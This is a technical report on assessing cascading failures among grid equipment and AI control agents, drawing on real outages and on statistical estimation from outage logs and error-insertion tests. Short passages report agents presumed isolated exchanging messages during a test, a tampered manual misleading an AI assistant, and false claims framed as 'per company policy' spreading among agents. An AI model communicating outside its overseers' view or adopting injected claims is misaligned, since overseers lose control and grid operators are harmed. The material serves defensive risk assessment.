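On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disappeared from the grid in northern Virginia within a minute and a half. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes the event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025).

A surge arrester, a device that protects equipment against lightning, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Relays disconnected the line within a fraction of a second. Relays commonly reconnect a line after a short circuit because most short circuits on overhead lines are brief. Here the controls tried three times at each end of the line, but the fault remained, so the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each short circuit reduced voltage in the area to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for less than a tenth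 of a second.

Data centres use batteries to keep their computers running through such dips. But repeated dips suggest something is wrong with the supply, so the control logic of many backup systems counts them. In a typical setting that NERC describes, three dips within a minute move the whole site to backup power, where it stays until someone reconnects it by hand. The relays kept retrying the line, which caused the dips that the data centres were counting.

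Both rules are sensible on their own. Retrying restores most lines within seconds, and disconnecting from an unreliable supply protects the computers. Together they removed more demand than a large reactor produces, because many data centres had similar rules and experienced the same dips. The data centres did not need to set one another off. This was close to a *common-cause error*, but every device worked as designed, so testing one site's backup system would have found nothing wrong.

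The grid coped easily. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, well within the typical range, and voltage reached about 7 percent above normal before operators switched off equipment that was supporting it. NERC was concerned because planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of large generators but not of so much demand at once. If voltage in the area had already been close to its limit, as it was in Spain, losing 1,500 megawatts of demand would have raised it further. This incident also involved conventional automation. For control agents, the equivalent of the three-dip rule is any threshold at which a whole fleet changes its behavior, whether an engineer set it or a model learned it. The assessor should ask each supplier for these thresholds and note which fleets share them.

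### Shared digital services: the Amazon outage of October 2025

Agents that share no settings may still depend on the same online service. On the night of 19 October 2025, the database service DynamoDB became unreachable in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia, and many websites and apps around the world stopped working. Amazon Web Services' post-incident report, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025), traces the outage to automated processes that interfered with one another.

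Programs find the database through DNS, which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. One Amazon program regularly writes a new plan for which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, in separate locations, apply the plans. The copies work independently so that the list stays up to date even if one fails.

That night one copy was unusually slow. When it started, it confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use. While it worked through its list, a faster copy applied a much newer plan and began its routine clean-up, which deletes old plans. The slow copy then reached the database's main entry and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Moments later the clean-up deleted the old plan, and all the addresses for the database disappeared with it. The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the copies could repair, so engineers had to step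 in.

The address book was wrong for less than three hours, but launches of new virtual machines took about 14 hours to return to normal. Amazon's system for managing physical servers used the database to keep track of them. When the database came back, the system tried to re-register so many servers at once that registrations expired before it could finish. Engineers had to slow the incoming work and restart parts of the system. Later, health checks tested new machines whose network connections weren't ready. The checks failed, so other automation took working capacity out of service, put it back when the next check passed, and took it out again. Engineers eventually switched off part of this automatic response.

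Although Amazon's report describes a failure of ordinary software that involved no AI agents and took down no power grid, it supports two additions to a coupling table. The first is a row for each digital service that agents need, even if the service isn't part of the grid. Battery fleets from rival suppliers are not independent if they keep their schedules in the same cloud region. The second is the longest possible delay between an agent's last check of the conditions and its action. Approving a discharge on a voltage reading from five seconds ago is usually safe, but in Spain the lines to France were lost within five seconds of the first trip near Badajoz.

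Data centres need electricity, so the grid and data centres can depend on each other. Other services, such as water and telephones, also depend on the grid.

### Strategic coupling: RAND's simulated grid

Agents can also affect one another through their choices. If the best output for one power plant depends on what the others produce, a poor choice by one changes the best choice for the rest. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied this dependence in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, the RAND working paper on a model grid where performance fell as AI spread.

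The game has two types of player. Generators choose how much power to produce and pay the cost of producing it. Load aggregators, companies that manage the demand of many customers, choose how much to consume and benefit from consumption. Each player also pays a large penalty when total supply and demand don't match:

player's payoff = own benefit or cost − λ × |mismatch|

λ is the working paper's symbol for a large number that gives the mismatch a heavy weight, and it is unrelated to the cascade coefficient. The score for the whole grid adds up all the benefits, subtracts all the costs, and subtracts the penalty once. When one player changes its choice and the others don't, its payoff therefore changes by exactly as much as the grid's score. If such a change raises the player's payoff, it also raises the grid's score.

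At each step, the program picks one player at random, and that player may change its choice unless a simulated network fault has cut it off. The player picks option a with a probability proportional to exp(T × u(a)), where u(a) is the payoff from that option. A high T makes the best option nearly certain, while a low T makes the choice more random. Even a very bad option has some chance of being picked. If its T × u is 7 lower than the best option's, for instance, the player picks it about once in 1,100 choices. If such an option is available at every step, the chance that someone picks it at least once in 1,000 steps is around 60 percent.

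Players with AI could consider every option, while those without it could consider only options close to their current choice, on the assumption that people avoid large jumps. Tapia and colleagues gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve players of each type, and also tried giving it to six players of only one type. They ran each case 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

The runs moved towards one of two states, a better one with a grid score near zero and a worse one with a score of about −4.5 million. With few AI players, the score rose slowly and then stayed high. With more players, it rose much faster, but more runs later dropped towards the worse state. The text is inconsistent about whether three or six AI players of each type gave the best balance of speed and stability.

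The size of the possible mistakes explains the drop. Suppose a plant is producing 200 megawatts. A player that can change output by only 10 megawatts at a time makes small mistakes, which the next player can correct. A player that can choose anything from 0 to 400 megawatts will usually choose well, but may occasionally be wrong by 200. The next player may be unable to correct an error that large, may be a generator when the situation calls for an aggregator, or may make a poor choice of its own. Correcting the error would take several players acting together, which the game has no way to arrange. Players without AI acted as a buffer because their moves were too small to do much harm.

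When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI players to nearby options as well, the drift stopped. The score settled at about −970,000, far better than in the worse state but still below the average of about −15,000 in runs with few AI players. They think a somewhat wider limit might do better, but they didn't test one. For real infrastructure, they recommend human oversight, or using AI only where a wrong output can't do disproportionate harm.

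This is thin evidence about AI. It comes from one model in a working paper without formal peer review. The model is based on an earlier game whose results the team could reproduce only in part. They found the same stable state far below zero, but also the better state, which the original had not shown. The drift also appeared in their version of the original game, where every player could consider every option and the players were not yet divided into those with and without AI. The simulation therefore compares wide and narrow choice, and uses "AI" as its label for wide choice. The team also tested three other advantages: deciding more often, losing the network connection less often, and picking the best option more reliably. None of them produced a similar drift.

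The model also has no line overloads or relay trips, so its worse state is an expensive, badly balanced grid rather than a blackout. Even so, the result gives a reason to record how far each agent can move its output in a single decision, because two agents with the same error rate can differ greatly in how much their errors disturb the others.

### How couplings get missed

Even with an actual blackout to examine, Spain's investigators needed nearly eleven months to establish how the failures had affected one another. *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, in Modern Power Systems, reports that the panel's first full account, published after five months, ran to 262 pages and left out root causes. Much of the evidence belonged to the companies that owned the plants. For several of the trips, Red Eléctrica had no measurements from the point where the plant met the main grid. Rouco notes that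 his own study would have been impossible with only public information. The panel now wants a permanent system for sharing such data so that investigators don't have to negotiate for it after each incident. An assessor working before any incident has even less evidence and will have to ask for relay settings and fault records as a condition of the assessment.

Small devices are particularly hard to see. Red Eléctrica reported that the effective demand on local networks rose by 434 megawatts in the last minute before the Granada trip. It could explain about 117 megawatts by a drop in output at generators it could observe, and it attributed the rest to rooftop panels and other units below one megawatt, which don't report to it. Data from inverter manufacturers later supported this, showing that rooftop systems tripped as the voltage on the main grid rose. Their combined loss was almost as large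 as the transformer loss at Granada that followed, though none of these systems was important enough for a list of major components.

Some couplings are missing because the model describes how equipment should behave rather than how it does. Red Eléctrica planned each day on the assumption that all plants would meet their voltage obligations, and some did not. A table built from grid codes and product manuals would contain the same mistake, because it would list conventional plants as holding voltage down. Each cell should record measured behaviour where measurements exist.

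Procedures are also easy to overlook, because people tend to think of them as solutions. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, reports that the agreed actions to counter the swings made the high voltage worse. In the table, the path from the solar plant in Badajoz to the relay near Granada includes the control room. In a note sponsored by Endesa and Iberdrola, EPRI counts more than one hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. It warns that operators can switch equipment faster than their software can show the consequences, because the software often runs only every five or ten minutes.

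Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, that shared models, shared data and synchronised automation create paths for errors that maps of physical connections don't show. In their hypothetical example, a grid operator's AI assistant draws on a tampered manual and recommends an unsafe switching action, and other tools then reuse the same false information. An assessor can look for such paths by tracing where each agent's documents, models and updates come from.

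A supplier's claim that two agents cannot communicate also needs testing. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents thought to be isolated had exchanged messages during a test at OpenAI the month before. If a cell in the table is empty because of such a claim, the assessor should mark it as unverified until someone has tried to prove the claim wrong.

Investigating small failures is probably the easiest way to find couplings. Spain had several warnings before its blackout. On 22 and 24 April, voltage at a substation in the west of the country moved by tens of kilovolts within minutes, according to Rouco. On the morning of the blackout, between 11:04 and 11:09, voltage rose by about 30 kilovolts in some places, and transformers supplying the railway tripped at two substations near Zaragoza while the main grid was still within its limits. Red Eléctrica calls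 this a possible prelude to the later trips. The panel recommends that operators check every unexpected generator trip in normal operation, so that they find faulty settings before a cascade exposes them. The same routine would work for control agents if their owners log what each agent reads and does.

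## Estimating the cascade coefficient from outage records

To estimate the values in a coupling table, an assessor needs a record of when past failures happened. Utilities keep such records for transmission lines, and since the 2000s researchers have used them to measure how readily one outage leads to another. The same method works for control agents if someone logs their failures as carefully as utilities log line outages. The existing estimates don't apply to agents because they describe lines and conventional automation.

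The cascade coefficient, λ, stands here for several closely related measures. The most common is the average number of later outages per outage, called propagation or the offspring mean. Some researchers calculate it separately for each generation. Others count generations instead of outages, and estimate either the probability that a cascade continues to another generation or the slope of a line fitted to the number of generations. With several types of failure, the largest eigenvalue of the interaction matrix serves the same purpose. These measures have different scales, so the same 14 years of data from one utility have produced values of 0.28, 0.13 and 3.0 without contradiction.

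### The branching process

The usual model is a branching process, which researchers elsewhere apply to family trees and epidemics. Each failure causes a random number of failures in the next generation, λ on average, independently of the other failures. One initial failure therefore leads to an average of λ failures in the next generation, λ² in the one after that, and so on. If λ is below 1, the cascade always dies out, and the mean total, including the initial failure, is

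1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

At λ = 0.5 the mean total is 2 failures, and at 0.9 it is 10. If λ is above 1, a cascade may keep growing until there is little left to fail. Errors in λ matter more the closer λ is to 1. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.30 increases the mean total only from 1.33 to 1.43, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the mean total from 10 to 20. Individual cascades can be far larger than the mean, and the distribution of their sizes has to be calculated separately.

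Most studies assume that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution. This is reasonable if one failure slightly raises the chance of failure in many other components. Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, add that the model only has to reproduce the number of outages, so a "parent" outage need not have caused its "child" outages. An outage log records which outages followed others, so a λ calculated from it may include outages that would have happened anyway.

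### From an outage log to an estimate

The log must identify each line and give the start time of each outage, to the minute or better. The assessor removes planned outages and sorts the rest by time. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) groups outages by two time gaps. An outage more than an hour after the previous one starts a new cascade, because operators have usually finished responding within an hour. Within a cascade, an outage more than a minute after the previous one starts a new generation, because relays have usually finished disconnecting and reconnecting lines within a minute.

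*Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with line outages at 15:22, 15:25, 15:27, 15:37 (two lines), 15:49 and 15:57. No gap between successive outages reaches an hour, so they form one cascade. The cascade has six generations because the two lines that failed at 15:37 belong to the same generation.

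By this definition, most cascades consist of a single generation. They have to stay in the data, because an assessor who dropped them would greatly overestimate how far failures spread. The estimate is the number of child outages in all cascades divided by the number of parent outages. Every outage counts as a parent, even if nothing followed it, and every outage after the first generation also counts as a child.

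Suppose the cascades in a log total 120 initial outages, followed by generations of 30, 9, 3 and 0. There are 42 children and 162 parents, so λ = 42/162 = 0.26. Each initial outage leads to an average of 162/120 = 1.35 outages, counting itself, which equals 1/(1 − λ).

Dividing the number of outages in each generation by the number in the one before gives 0.25, 0.30, 0.33 and 0. Outages seem to spread more readily as a cascade goes on, but the average barely reflects this because 120 of the 162 parents are initial outages. The final zero is only weak evidence against this trend, because even if λ were still 0.33, three outages would have no children about 37 percent of the time.

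### What one utility's records show

The best-studied record comes from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the high-voltage grid in the north-western United States and publishes its outage data. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) found 6,687 cascades among 10,942 automatic line outages over 14 years from 1999. Of these cascades, 84 percent stopped at the first generation, and the average λ was 0.28. About 26 percent of the cascades had more than one outage, and 0.7 percent had ten or more.

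The 2016 study counted the outages in each generation of the same record. The ratios in the last column follow from its counts.

| Generation | Outages | Outages in the next generation per outage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,911 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1,347 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 497 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 272 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 170 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 114 | 0.79 |

Dobson and Carreras found nearly the same pattern in a ten-year record that may overlap with this one. Their average λ was 0.29, but λ rose from 0.18 at the first step to about 0.75 from the fifth onward. An initial outage leads to about 0.4 further outages on average, but once a cascade is five generations old, a λ of 0.75 implies about three further outages for every line in the latest generation.

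The rise may occur because each outage weakens the grid, but part of it may be a sorting effect. Suppose λ is fixed at the values the 2017 study found, 0.13 on quiet days and 0.55 in bad weather, and four in five initial outages happen on quiet days. Cascades on quiet days die out sooner, so later generations come mostly from bad weather. The average λ would rise from 0.21 to 0.35 and then 0.47, even though no cascade had become more likely to spread. Sorting between these two values can't explain the whole rise, because the average could never exceed 0.55 and the recorded values do. Either the grid does weaken or some days are much worse than the average bad-weather day.

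Unrelated outages also fall within the same hour by chance. To measure this effect, Dobson and colleagues assigned random times to the observed outages. This reduced λ from 0.28 to 0.08, so most of the 0.28 reflects real clustering. But the 0.08 applies only to this grid, because chance alone gives a λ of about 1 − e^(−r) with r unrelated outages per hour and a one-hour gap. A region with ten times as many outages would have a λ of almost 0.6 without any cascading.

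Ren and Dobson's data come from a smaller grid of about 200 lines, which had 396 outages in roughly nine years, 296 of them initial. That gives λ = 100/396 = 0.25, close to the Bonneville value. They had to leave out about 260 outages from two days of flashovers (arcs across insulation) because the log gave no times for them. If all of these had been later outages, λ would have been 0.55.

### Counting generations

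A single λ describes cascades poorly if its value triples or quadruples as they progress. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) therefore counted the generations in each Bonneville cascade. The share of cascades with exactly k generations was nearly proportional to 1/k^s, a pattern called a Zipf distribution. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the shares fall along a straight line with slope −s. Dobson calls s the System Event Propagation Slope Index, or SEPSI.

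For the whole record, SEPSI was 3.0. At that value, 17 percent of cascades continue past their first generation, 38 percent of those that reach the second continue past it, and 82 percent of those that reach the tenth do the same. SEPSI can therefore describe in one number how the chance of continuing rises with each generation. A lower SEPSI means more long cascades. During storms it fell to 2.2, which raises the share of cascades with ten or more generations from 0.5 to 3.7 percent.

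The 95 percent confidence interval for a SEPSI near 3 is about ±5/√n, where n is the number of cascades. With a thousand cascades, the interval is ±0.16, and the probability of a cascade of ten or more generations can be estimated to within a factor of about 1.5. This utility has 478 cascades a year, so collecting a thousand would take about two years. Dobson gives 1.3 years, but he seems to have divided by the utility's 782 outages a year. He tested the pattern only on this utility and proposed checking it on other grids and other infrastructure.

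### Influence graphs

Unlike λ and SEPSI, an influence graph shows which outages tend to follow which. Its arrows between lines represent the probability that an outage of one line follows an outage of another. Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015), in *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, built one from simulated cascades. They argue that models in which failures spread only between neighbours fit power grids badly, because the next outage may be far away. The Bonneville data support this argument, since in 60 percent of steps from one generation to the next, the outages were neither on the same line nor on a neighbouring one, and half of the steps covered more than 100 miles of network.

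Zhou, Dobson and colleagues (2019) used real outages from Bonneville in *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data*. They explain the method with four invented cascades on three lines. Line 1 fails by itself three times, followed once by line 3 and twice by nothing, so the probability that line 3 follows line 1 is one third. If two lines fail in the same minute, the pair gets its own node in the graph, which avoids having to guess which of them led to the next outage. The graph needed only 1,094 of the vast number of possible combinations of 614 lines.

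The graph also shows which lines appear most often in the later parts of long cascades. Zhou and colleagues took the top ten and reduced each one's probability of failing after other lines by 80 percent. In the model, this made cascades of ten or more generations 45 percent less likely, compared with an average of 11 percent when they made the same change to ten random lines. None of the top ten was among the ten lines that most often failed first. If control agents behave similarly, ranking them by how often they fail first will overlook the ones that prolong cascades.

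Nobody tested these upgrades on a real grid. The calculation assumes that each generation depends only on the one before and that the grid stayed the same for 14 years. The graph also cannot include any combination of lines that never failed together during that time.

### Several types of failure

Most of the early losses in the Iberian blackout were power plants, so a log of line outages would have missed them. If different types of failure cause one another, counting only one type leaves out every causal path that passes through the others. The invented interaction matrix below illustrates this for control agents and equipment.

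| | Agent failures caused | Equipment failures caused |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent failure** | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **One equipment failure** | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Agents alone have a λ of 0.2, and equipment alone has 0.3. But 100 agent failures cause 20 agent failures and 30 equipment failures, those 50 cause 31 more, and those 31 cause about 18 or 19. Each generation soon has 0.6 times as many failures as the previous one. That ratio is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is

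(a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)) / 2 = (0.5 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.6

The cascade dies out if this number is below 1. One agent failure leads to a mean total of 2.27 failures, compared with 1.25 if failures spread only between agents. Estimating λ from a log of agent failures alone would give about 0.37, because the log would include agent failures caused by equipment but omit the equipment failures in between.

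Logs seldom show which type of failure caused which. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, start by guessing how many failures of each type a failure causes on average, then improve the guesses. Suppose 20 agent failures and 30 equipment failures in one generation are followed by 16 agent failures in the next, and the current guesses are that each agent failure causes 0.2 agent failures and each equipment failure causes 0.4. The agent failures should then have caused 4 of the 16 and the equipment failures 12, so the method divides them that way. It does the same for every generation, calculates new averages from the totals, and repeats until the averages settle, which took four to seven rounds in their tests.

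Qi and colleagues applied the method to simulated cascades on a standard test grid with 118 buses (the junctions where lines meet). Separate estimates gave λ = 0.45 for line outages, 0.48 for units of lost customer load and 0.14 for buses cut off from the grid. Lines and lost load together gave 0.55, and all three types gave 0.64. They conclude that looking at only one type underestimates how far outages propagate.

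Qi and colleagues' matrix supports this less than the headline figures suggest. One line outage causes 0.45 further line outages and 0.42 units of lost load, but one unit of lost load causes only 0.0018 line outages. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is therefore about 0.45, no higher than for lines alone. The 0.55 comes from dividing all children by all parents, regardless of type. Qi and colleagues note the mismatch and prefer the simple division because it doesn't require assuming a Poisson distribution. But the result of that division also rises when a second type of failure adds damage without causing further failures, as lost load mostly did here. Additional types bring a grid closer to an unstoppable cascade only when failures pass in both directions between types, as they do between agents and equipment in the invented matrix.

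Estimating more types at once also takes more data. Qi and colleagues needed 1,400 simulated cascades to estimate line outages alone and 6,500 to estimate line outages and lost load together. At the rate cascades appear in Bonneville's records, collecting 6,500 would take almost 14 years.

### How estimates go wrong

The Bonneville outages give these values of λ under different choices. The half-hour value and the value without repeats are calculations from published counts.

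| Outages and rule | λ |
|---|---|
| All outages, one-hour gap between cascades | 0.28 |
| Half-hour gap between cascades | 0.22 at most |
| Repeat outages of the same line left out | About 0.19 |
| Cascades with a weather-related outage | 0.55 |
| Cascades without one | 0.13 |
| Cascades starting between 3 and 8 pm | 0.36 |
| Cascades starting at other hours | 0.25 |

**The time gap.** Dobson and Carreras doubled both of their gaps and found that the estimates for each generation hardly changed. Shortening the gap makes more difference. With half an hour between cascades, the 2016 study counted 7,332 cascades instead of 6,687. Each additional cascade turns at least one later outage into an initial one, so λ falls to 0.22 or lower. The study checked the shorter gap's effect only on how far apart successive outages were, and that barely changed. An assessor can test how much λ depends on the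 gap by recalculating it with gaps from 15 minutes to two hours, and can report a range if it keeps changing.

The one-minute gap between generations is a bigger problem for fast automation. In Spain, 27 seconds passed between the transformer trip near Granada and the final collapse, so the rule would put the whole sequence in one generation and count no propagation. The Bonneville record may contain milder cases. In that record, 12 percent of initial events involved more than one outage, whereas chance would explain 0.2 percent at most. The 2017 study suggests that breaker layouts, which can disconnect two lines for one fault, explain many of these, but some could be cascades too fast for a log kept in minutes. Logs for control agents need finer time stamps, and the gap between generations needs to match how quickly the agents act.

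Over a wide area, the main danger is grouping unrelated outages into one cascade. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Extracting Resilience Events from Utility Outage Data*, solve this by grouping outages only if they are close in both time and place. They wanted to identify storms, and they don't estimate λ. Bonneville's outages spread so far that a distance limit could split real cascades. A limit makes even less sense for agents that share a cloud service, since they can fail together however far apart they are.

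The estimate also depends on whether repeated outages of the same line are counted. In 23 percent of the steps between generations, the same line failed again. Zhou and colleagues ignored repeats, which appears to be why they worked with 9,741 outages instead of 10,942. If all the missing outages were later outages, leaving them out lowers λ to about 0.19. Their estimate for cascades of ten or more generations is 0.22 percent, less than half of Dobson's 0.5 percent from the same utility, probably mainly because of how they treated repeats. Records of agent failures also need a rule for repeats, since an agent can fail, restart and fail again.

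A storm can knock out many lines in an hour without any outage causing another. The 2017 study found an average of 8.1 outages per line per year during storms and 1.1 at other times. If a storm covered all 614 lines, the higher rate would mean 0.57 outages an hour, and chance alone would give a λ of about 0.4. Most storms cover less of the grid, so the effect is usually smaller. Still, the 0.55 for bad weather does not measure outages causing other outages, and Dobson and colleagues themselves question the method in storms.

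The classification method probably widens the contrast, because a cascade counted as weather-related if at least one of its outages had a weather code, and long cascades have more chances to include one. Dispatchers also entered "unknown" as the cause of 22 percent of outages.

Weather inflates an estimate if λ rises sharply in storm hours and the later outages lie along the storm's path. The assessor should then estimate the coefficient separately for storm hours and repeat the random-times test within them. A common-cause error can inflate the estimate for control agents in the same way. If a faulty update reaches 40 batteries over half an hour, their failures look like a cascade in the log, although none of them caused another. The assessor could tell the two apart if the log included version numbers and data sources.

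A single large cascade can dominate the estimate of λ in a small data set. If the earlier example with 162 outages had one more cascade, with one initial outage and 40 later ones, λ would rise from 0.26 to 0.40. Even in Dobson and Carreras's data, which covers 5,227 cascades, the longest cascade had 110 generations and supplied at least 4 percent of all child outages. To check for this effect, the assessor can recalculate λ without the largest cascade. If λ changes much, the assessor should report both values, because the large event matters most for risk.

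Very large cascades can also lower the estimate, because little is left to fail near the end. *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues, 2006) modifies the standard calculation to avoid this.

The Bonneville estimates cover 1999 to about 2012, so they predate most of today's large batteries and data centres. No newer estimate of λ from outage records seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, although the data exist. *The improvement in transmission resilience metrics from reduced outages or faster restoration* (2025) uses records that NERC has collected since 2015 for equipment above 100 kilovolts, but it measures the size of outage events and the speed of recovery, not λ. Outsiders can rarely repeat such work because detailed records are generally not public, as *Recovering Plausible Transmission Outage Scenarios* (2026) points out.

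Some recent figures can be mistaken for λ. In the simulated windstorms of *Electrical Power Grid Reliability Assessment Exposed to Straight Line Winds* (2026), about 4.9 percent of the lines that survived the wind then failed through cascading. This is a share of the surviving lines, so it can't be compared with the λ of 0.28, which is a number of failures per failure.

An assessor with a long record can estimate λ separately for the first and second halves and compare the results. A clear difference suggests that the older data no longer apply. Using only recent years helps, but leaves fewer cascades to estimate from. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026) proposes using outage records to estimate how a line's chance of tripping rises with its overload. That relationship may still hold when the power flows change. However, it covers only overloads, so it would not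 have accounted for the rising voltage in Spain.

Ren and Dobson drew samples of 25 cascades, about one year's worth on the grid they studied, and the resulting estimates of λ had a standard deviation of 0.14. If the true value were 0.25, an estimate from one year could therefore be close to 0 or 0.5. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of cascades, so all 226 of their cascades give roughly 0.25 ± 0.09 (two standard deviations). If Bonneville's cascades varied as much, its 6,687 would give about 0.28 ± 0.02.

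The bootstrap gives a range for λ without assuming a particular distribution. A computer draws cascades at random from the record, allowing the same one more than once, until it has as many as the record contains. It calculates λ, repeats the procedure perhaps 500 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. It must draw whole cascades, because drawing single outages would break up the sequences that λ measures. If many cascades come from the same storm, drawing whole days or weeks is safer.

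No bootstrap sample can contain a cascade larger than the largest on record, and resampling does not show how λ would change with a different time gap or treatment of weather. For Bonneville, those choices change λ by much more than 0.02. An assessor should therefore calculate a bootstrap range for each reasonable choice and report the lowest and highest values alongside the main estimate.

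## Estimating the cascade coefficient for AI agents before deployment

A new control agent has no outage record, and if it errs once in a million decisions, a useful record could take years to build up. An assessor can instead insert a known error into one agent, run the system with and without the error, and count the other agents that go wrong each time. This test can't show how often agents err, but the assessor doesn't need to know that to estimate λ, which only describes what follows an error. Several groups ran related experiments on language-model agents in 2026, using questions, puzzles and data analysis rather than power grids.

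### Running the system twice

1. Choose a scenario, such as a hot evening with one line out of service, and save every input the agents will receive.
2. Run the system normally and log what each agent reads and does.
3. Run it again from the same starting point, but replace one agent's decision with a wrong one, for example "charge" in place of "discharge".
4. Mark every other agent that decided correctly in the normal run and wrongly in the altered one.
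5. Among these, count the agents that reacted directly to the first agent. They are the first generation. Agents that reacted to them belong to later generations.
6. Repeat with other agents, errors and scenarios, and divide the first-generation errors by the number of insertions.

If 200 insertions lead to 60 first-generation errors, λ is 0.3, the average per insertion. With several types of agent, the assessor calculates this average for each cell of the interaction matrix. An overall average also needs weights for how often each type errs in practice, and these may be guesses for a new agent.

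Language models can give different answers to the same input, so two normal runs will also differ. The assessor therefore needs to compare pairs of normal runs, count the differences in the same way, and subtract the result. This background difference can be large. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) measured how far one agent's judgements shifted another agent's preferences and found an average coefficient of 0.202. When coin flips replaced the judgements, the average was still 0.134. With only six pairs of agents in each group, the difference between the two averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

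Another control changes a message without making it false, to test whether unexpected wording alone affects the agents. The assessor also has to define what counts as a wrong decision before the first run. For agents that write text, mentioning a false claim in order to reject it should not count. For agents that control batteries, a decision might count as wrong if the output differs from the correct one by more than 1 megawatt in the direction that makes the disturbance worse.

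The estimate of λ can depend heavily on the kind of error inserted. In *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a false claim stated plainly in a message seldom reached the final result, although it did so in 46.7 percent of runs for one combination of software and task. The same kind of claim accompanied by a phrase like "per company policy" reached the final result in at least 85 percent of runs in five of the six software frameworks. An assessor who tried only the plain version would have put λ near zero. Assessors should therefore insert errors that resemble mistakes from the agents' own test logs, and report λ separately for each kind.

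### How many runs a given precision takes

If the number of further errors per insertion follows a Poisson distribution, a 95 percent interval of ±w around λ takes about

n = 3.84 × λ / w²

insertions. The table rounds up.

| λ | Insertions for ±0.1 | Insertions for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39 | 154 |
| 0.3 | 116 | 461 |
| 0.9 | 346 | 1,383 |

Subtracting a background adds its uncertainty to the estimate. If insertions give 0.4 and pairs of normal runs give 0.1, λ is 0.3, but a precision of ±0.1 then requires 192 insertions and 192 normal pairs. Repeating one scenario a hundred times gives much less information than running a hundred different scenarios, so a bootstrap should resample whole scenarios.

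Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested how quickly such estimates stabilize for six agents. With 100 measurements per agent, the range of estimates was 19 to 24 percent as wide as with five, close to the 22 percent that a square-root rule predicts. Another 50 measurements per agent narrowed it only to 16 to 19 percent, so they chose 100 as a compromise between stability and cost.

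If an assessor inserts n errors and none spreads, the share of errors that would spread is probably below 3/n (the 95 percent limit). Showing that fewer than one error in a thousand spreads would therefore take 3,000 insertions with none spreading, and the result would apply only to the conditions tested. In the earlier example of 500 agents, one error in a hundred disturbed the grid enough to cause another. A hundred insertions under randomly chosen conditions would have a 37 percent chance of including no such case, so the assessor should test stressed conditions separately.

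### When an error grows: βρ(A) > δ

Xie and colleagues also propose an equation for how a false claim spreads among agents that exchange messages in rounds.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s_i(t) | The probability that agent i relies on the false claim in round t |
| A | A table with a 1 in row i, column j if agent i reads what agent j writes, and a 0 otherwise |
| β | The probability that reading the claim from one agent makes another adopt it in the next round |
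| δ | The probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round, through checking or forgetting |
| ρ(A) | The spectral radius of A, meaning its largest eigenvalue in absolute size |

The equation is

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β s_j(t))]

where the product Π runs over every agent j that i reads. The first term covers agents that already had the claim and kept it. The second covers agents that didn't have it and adopted it from at least one of the others.

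While all the probabilities are small, their products are negligible, and the equation simplifies to

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

where I is the identity matrix. After a few rounds, the probabilities typically grow or shrink by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round. They grow if that factor exceeds 1, which is the same as βρ(A) > δ.

Take a coordinator that exchanges messages with four battery agents, which don't write to one another. For this network ρ(A) is 2, the square root of the number of batteries. Let β be 0.2 and δ be 0.3, so that βρ(A) is 0.4 and the claim should grow by a factor of 1.1. Suppose the coordinator has a 2 percent chance of holding the claim and each battery agent has 1 percent. In the next round,

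coordinator: 0.7 × 2% + 0.2 × (4 × 1%) = 2.2%

each battery agent: 0.7 × 1% + 0.2 × 2% = 1.1%

Everything has grown by a tenth. If better checking raises δ to 0.5, the results are 1.8 and 0.9 percent, and the claim dies out.

An agent holds the claim for 1/δ rounds on average, so βρ(A)/δ is the equivalent of λ for the whole network. Its value is 1.33 with the weaker checking and 0.8 with the stronger checking.

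The condition can miss cascades in networks without loops. If messages travel only one way, from each agent to the next, ρ(A) is zero. The condition then implies that no error grows at first, however readily the agents accept false claims. A false claim can't circulate in such a network, but it can still reach every agent downstream. In Xie and colleagues' layered arrangement, where work passes from stage to stage, the claim reached 92 percent of agents. An assessor should calculate ρ(A) and also check how many agents lie downstream of each one.

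### How well the model fitted

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to the average spread of an error in four arrangements of agents.

| Arrangement | β | δ | Agents with the claim at the end | Typical error of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central agent | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% | 3 points |
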